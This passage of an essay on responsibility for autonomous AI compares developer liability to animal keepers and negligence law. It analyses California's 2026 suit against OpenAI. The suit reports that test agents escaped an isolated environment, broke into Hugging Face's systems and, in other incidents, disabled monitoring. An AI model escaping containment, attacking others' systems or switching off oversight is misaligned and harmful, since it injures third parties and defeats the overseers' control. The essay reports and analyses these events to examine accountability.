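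Matthias saw only two choices, to stop using such machines or to accept the responsibility gap, and he dismissed the first as unrealistic. His argument therefore assumes that their use is inevitable. But if a company can decline to release a machine whose behaviour it can't predict, it controls the decision to release it and may be to blame for that decision, even though it could not have foreseen the harm in detail.

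The law has long treated animals in this way. In many legal systems, the keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for the harm it does, even though the keeper did not direct the tiger and could not predict whom it would bite. The keeper is responsible because they chose to have a tiger and knew what tigers are like. The rule for ordinary dogs is often milder and takes into account whether the dog had shown signs of being dangerous.

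Lanier's insistence on the word "tool" matters less than he supposed, because a court can hold a machine's owner responsible without deciding whether the machine is a tool or a creature. Calling the machine a tool might even do harm if engineers then assumed it would do nothing on its own initiative and guarded it badly.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about their safety (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

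Bonta accused OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and failing to monitor its experiments. He did not have to claim that anyone at the company ordered the attack or expected that particular one. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If enough of those incidents happened before July, OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble even though it could not have known what its agents would do next, like the owner of a dog that has already bitten people.

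Bonta also cited OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. The report supports his request for court orders covering future conduct, though it can't show what OpenAI knew in July.

The suit relies on two laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also asked for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

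80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, but the orders and the profits look like the more serious threats.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. If every laboratory has the same problem, it is probably hard to solve, and a court may take that into account. But it also means that OpenAI knew about the problem. American courts have been unsympathetic to the excuse that everyone else does the same. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even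 though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

That case concerned negligence, and California's suit rests on other laws, but the same issue arises whenever a company points to its competitors. Amodei wanted the law to settle it as Hand did. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect them. Mowshowitz agreed but thought liability alone was not enough.

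### Autonomy and abdication

Lanier had written that there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility. The break-in contradicts that claim if it is taken literally. OpenAI's agents did something that nobody at the company had told them to do, and they would have done it whatever anyone believed about who was to blame. Autonomy in this sense describes only how a machine behaves, so people can acknowledge it without abdicating responsibility, and California's attorney general still refused to excuse the company.

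Lanier's equation is more useful as a rule for investigating such cases. An investigator who accepts "the agents did it" as a full explanation will miss the decisions that gave them the opportunity. People chose to run the test, decided how to isolate it and judged that the monitoring was good enough. They can explain those decisions and make better ones next time, even if the agents are unpredictable. The complaint follows this method.

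Lanier's later description of AI as a collaboration is harder to reconcile with his original argument. The millions of people who wrote the text that language models learn from may deserve credit and money, but they did not decide to test agents that could attack other companies' computers. A company could use this description as a new excuse, claiming that its model merely reflects what humanity has written. To keep his original argument, Lanier has to distinguish the people who supplied the data from the few who decided what to do with it.

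Holding those few responsible also works only while they can still carry out a court's decision. OpenAI can obey an order to isolate its tests because it still runs the computers, but the makers of the machines Russell feared might not be able to.
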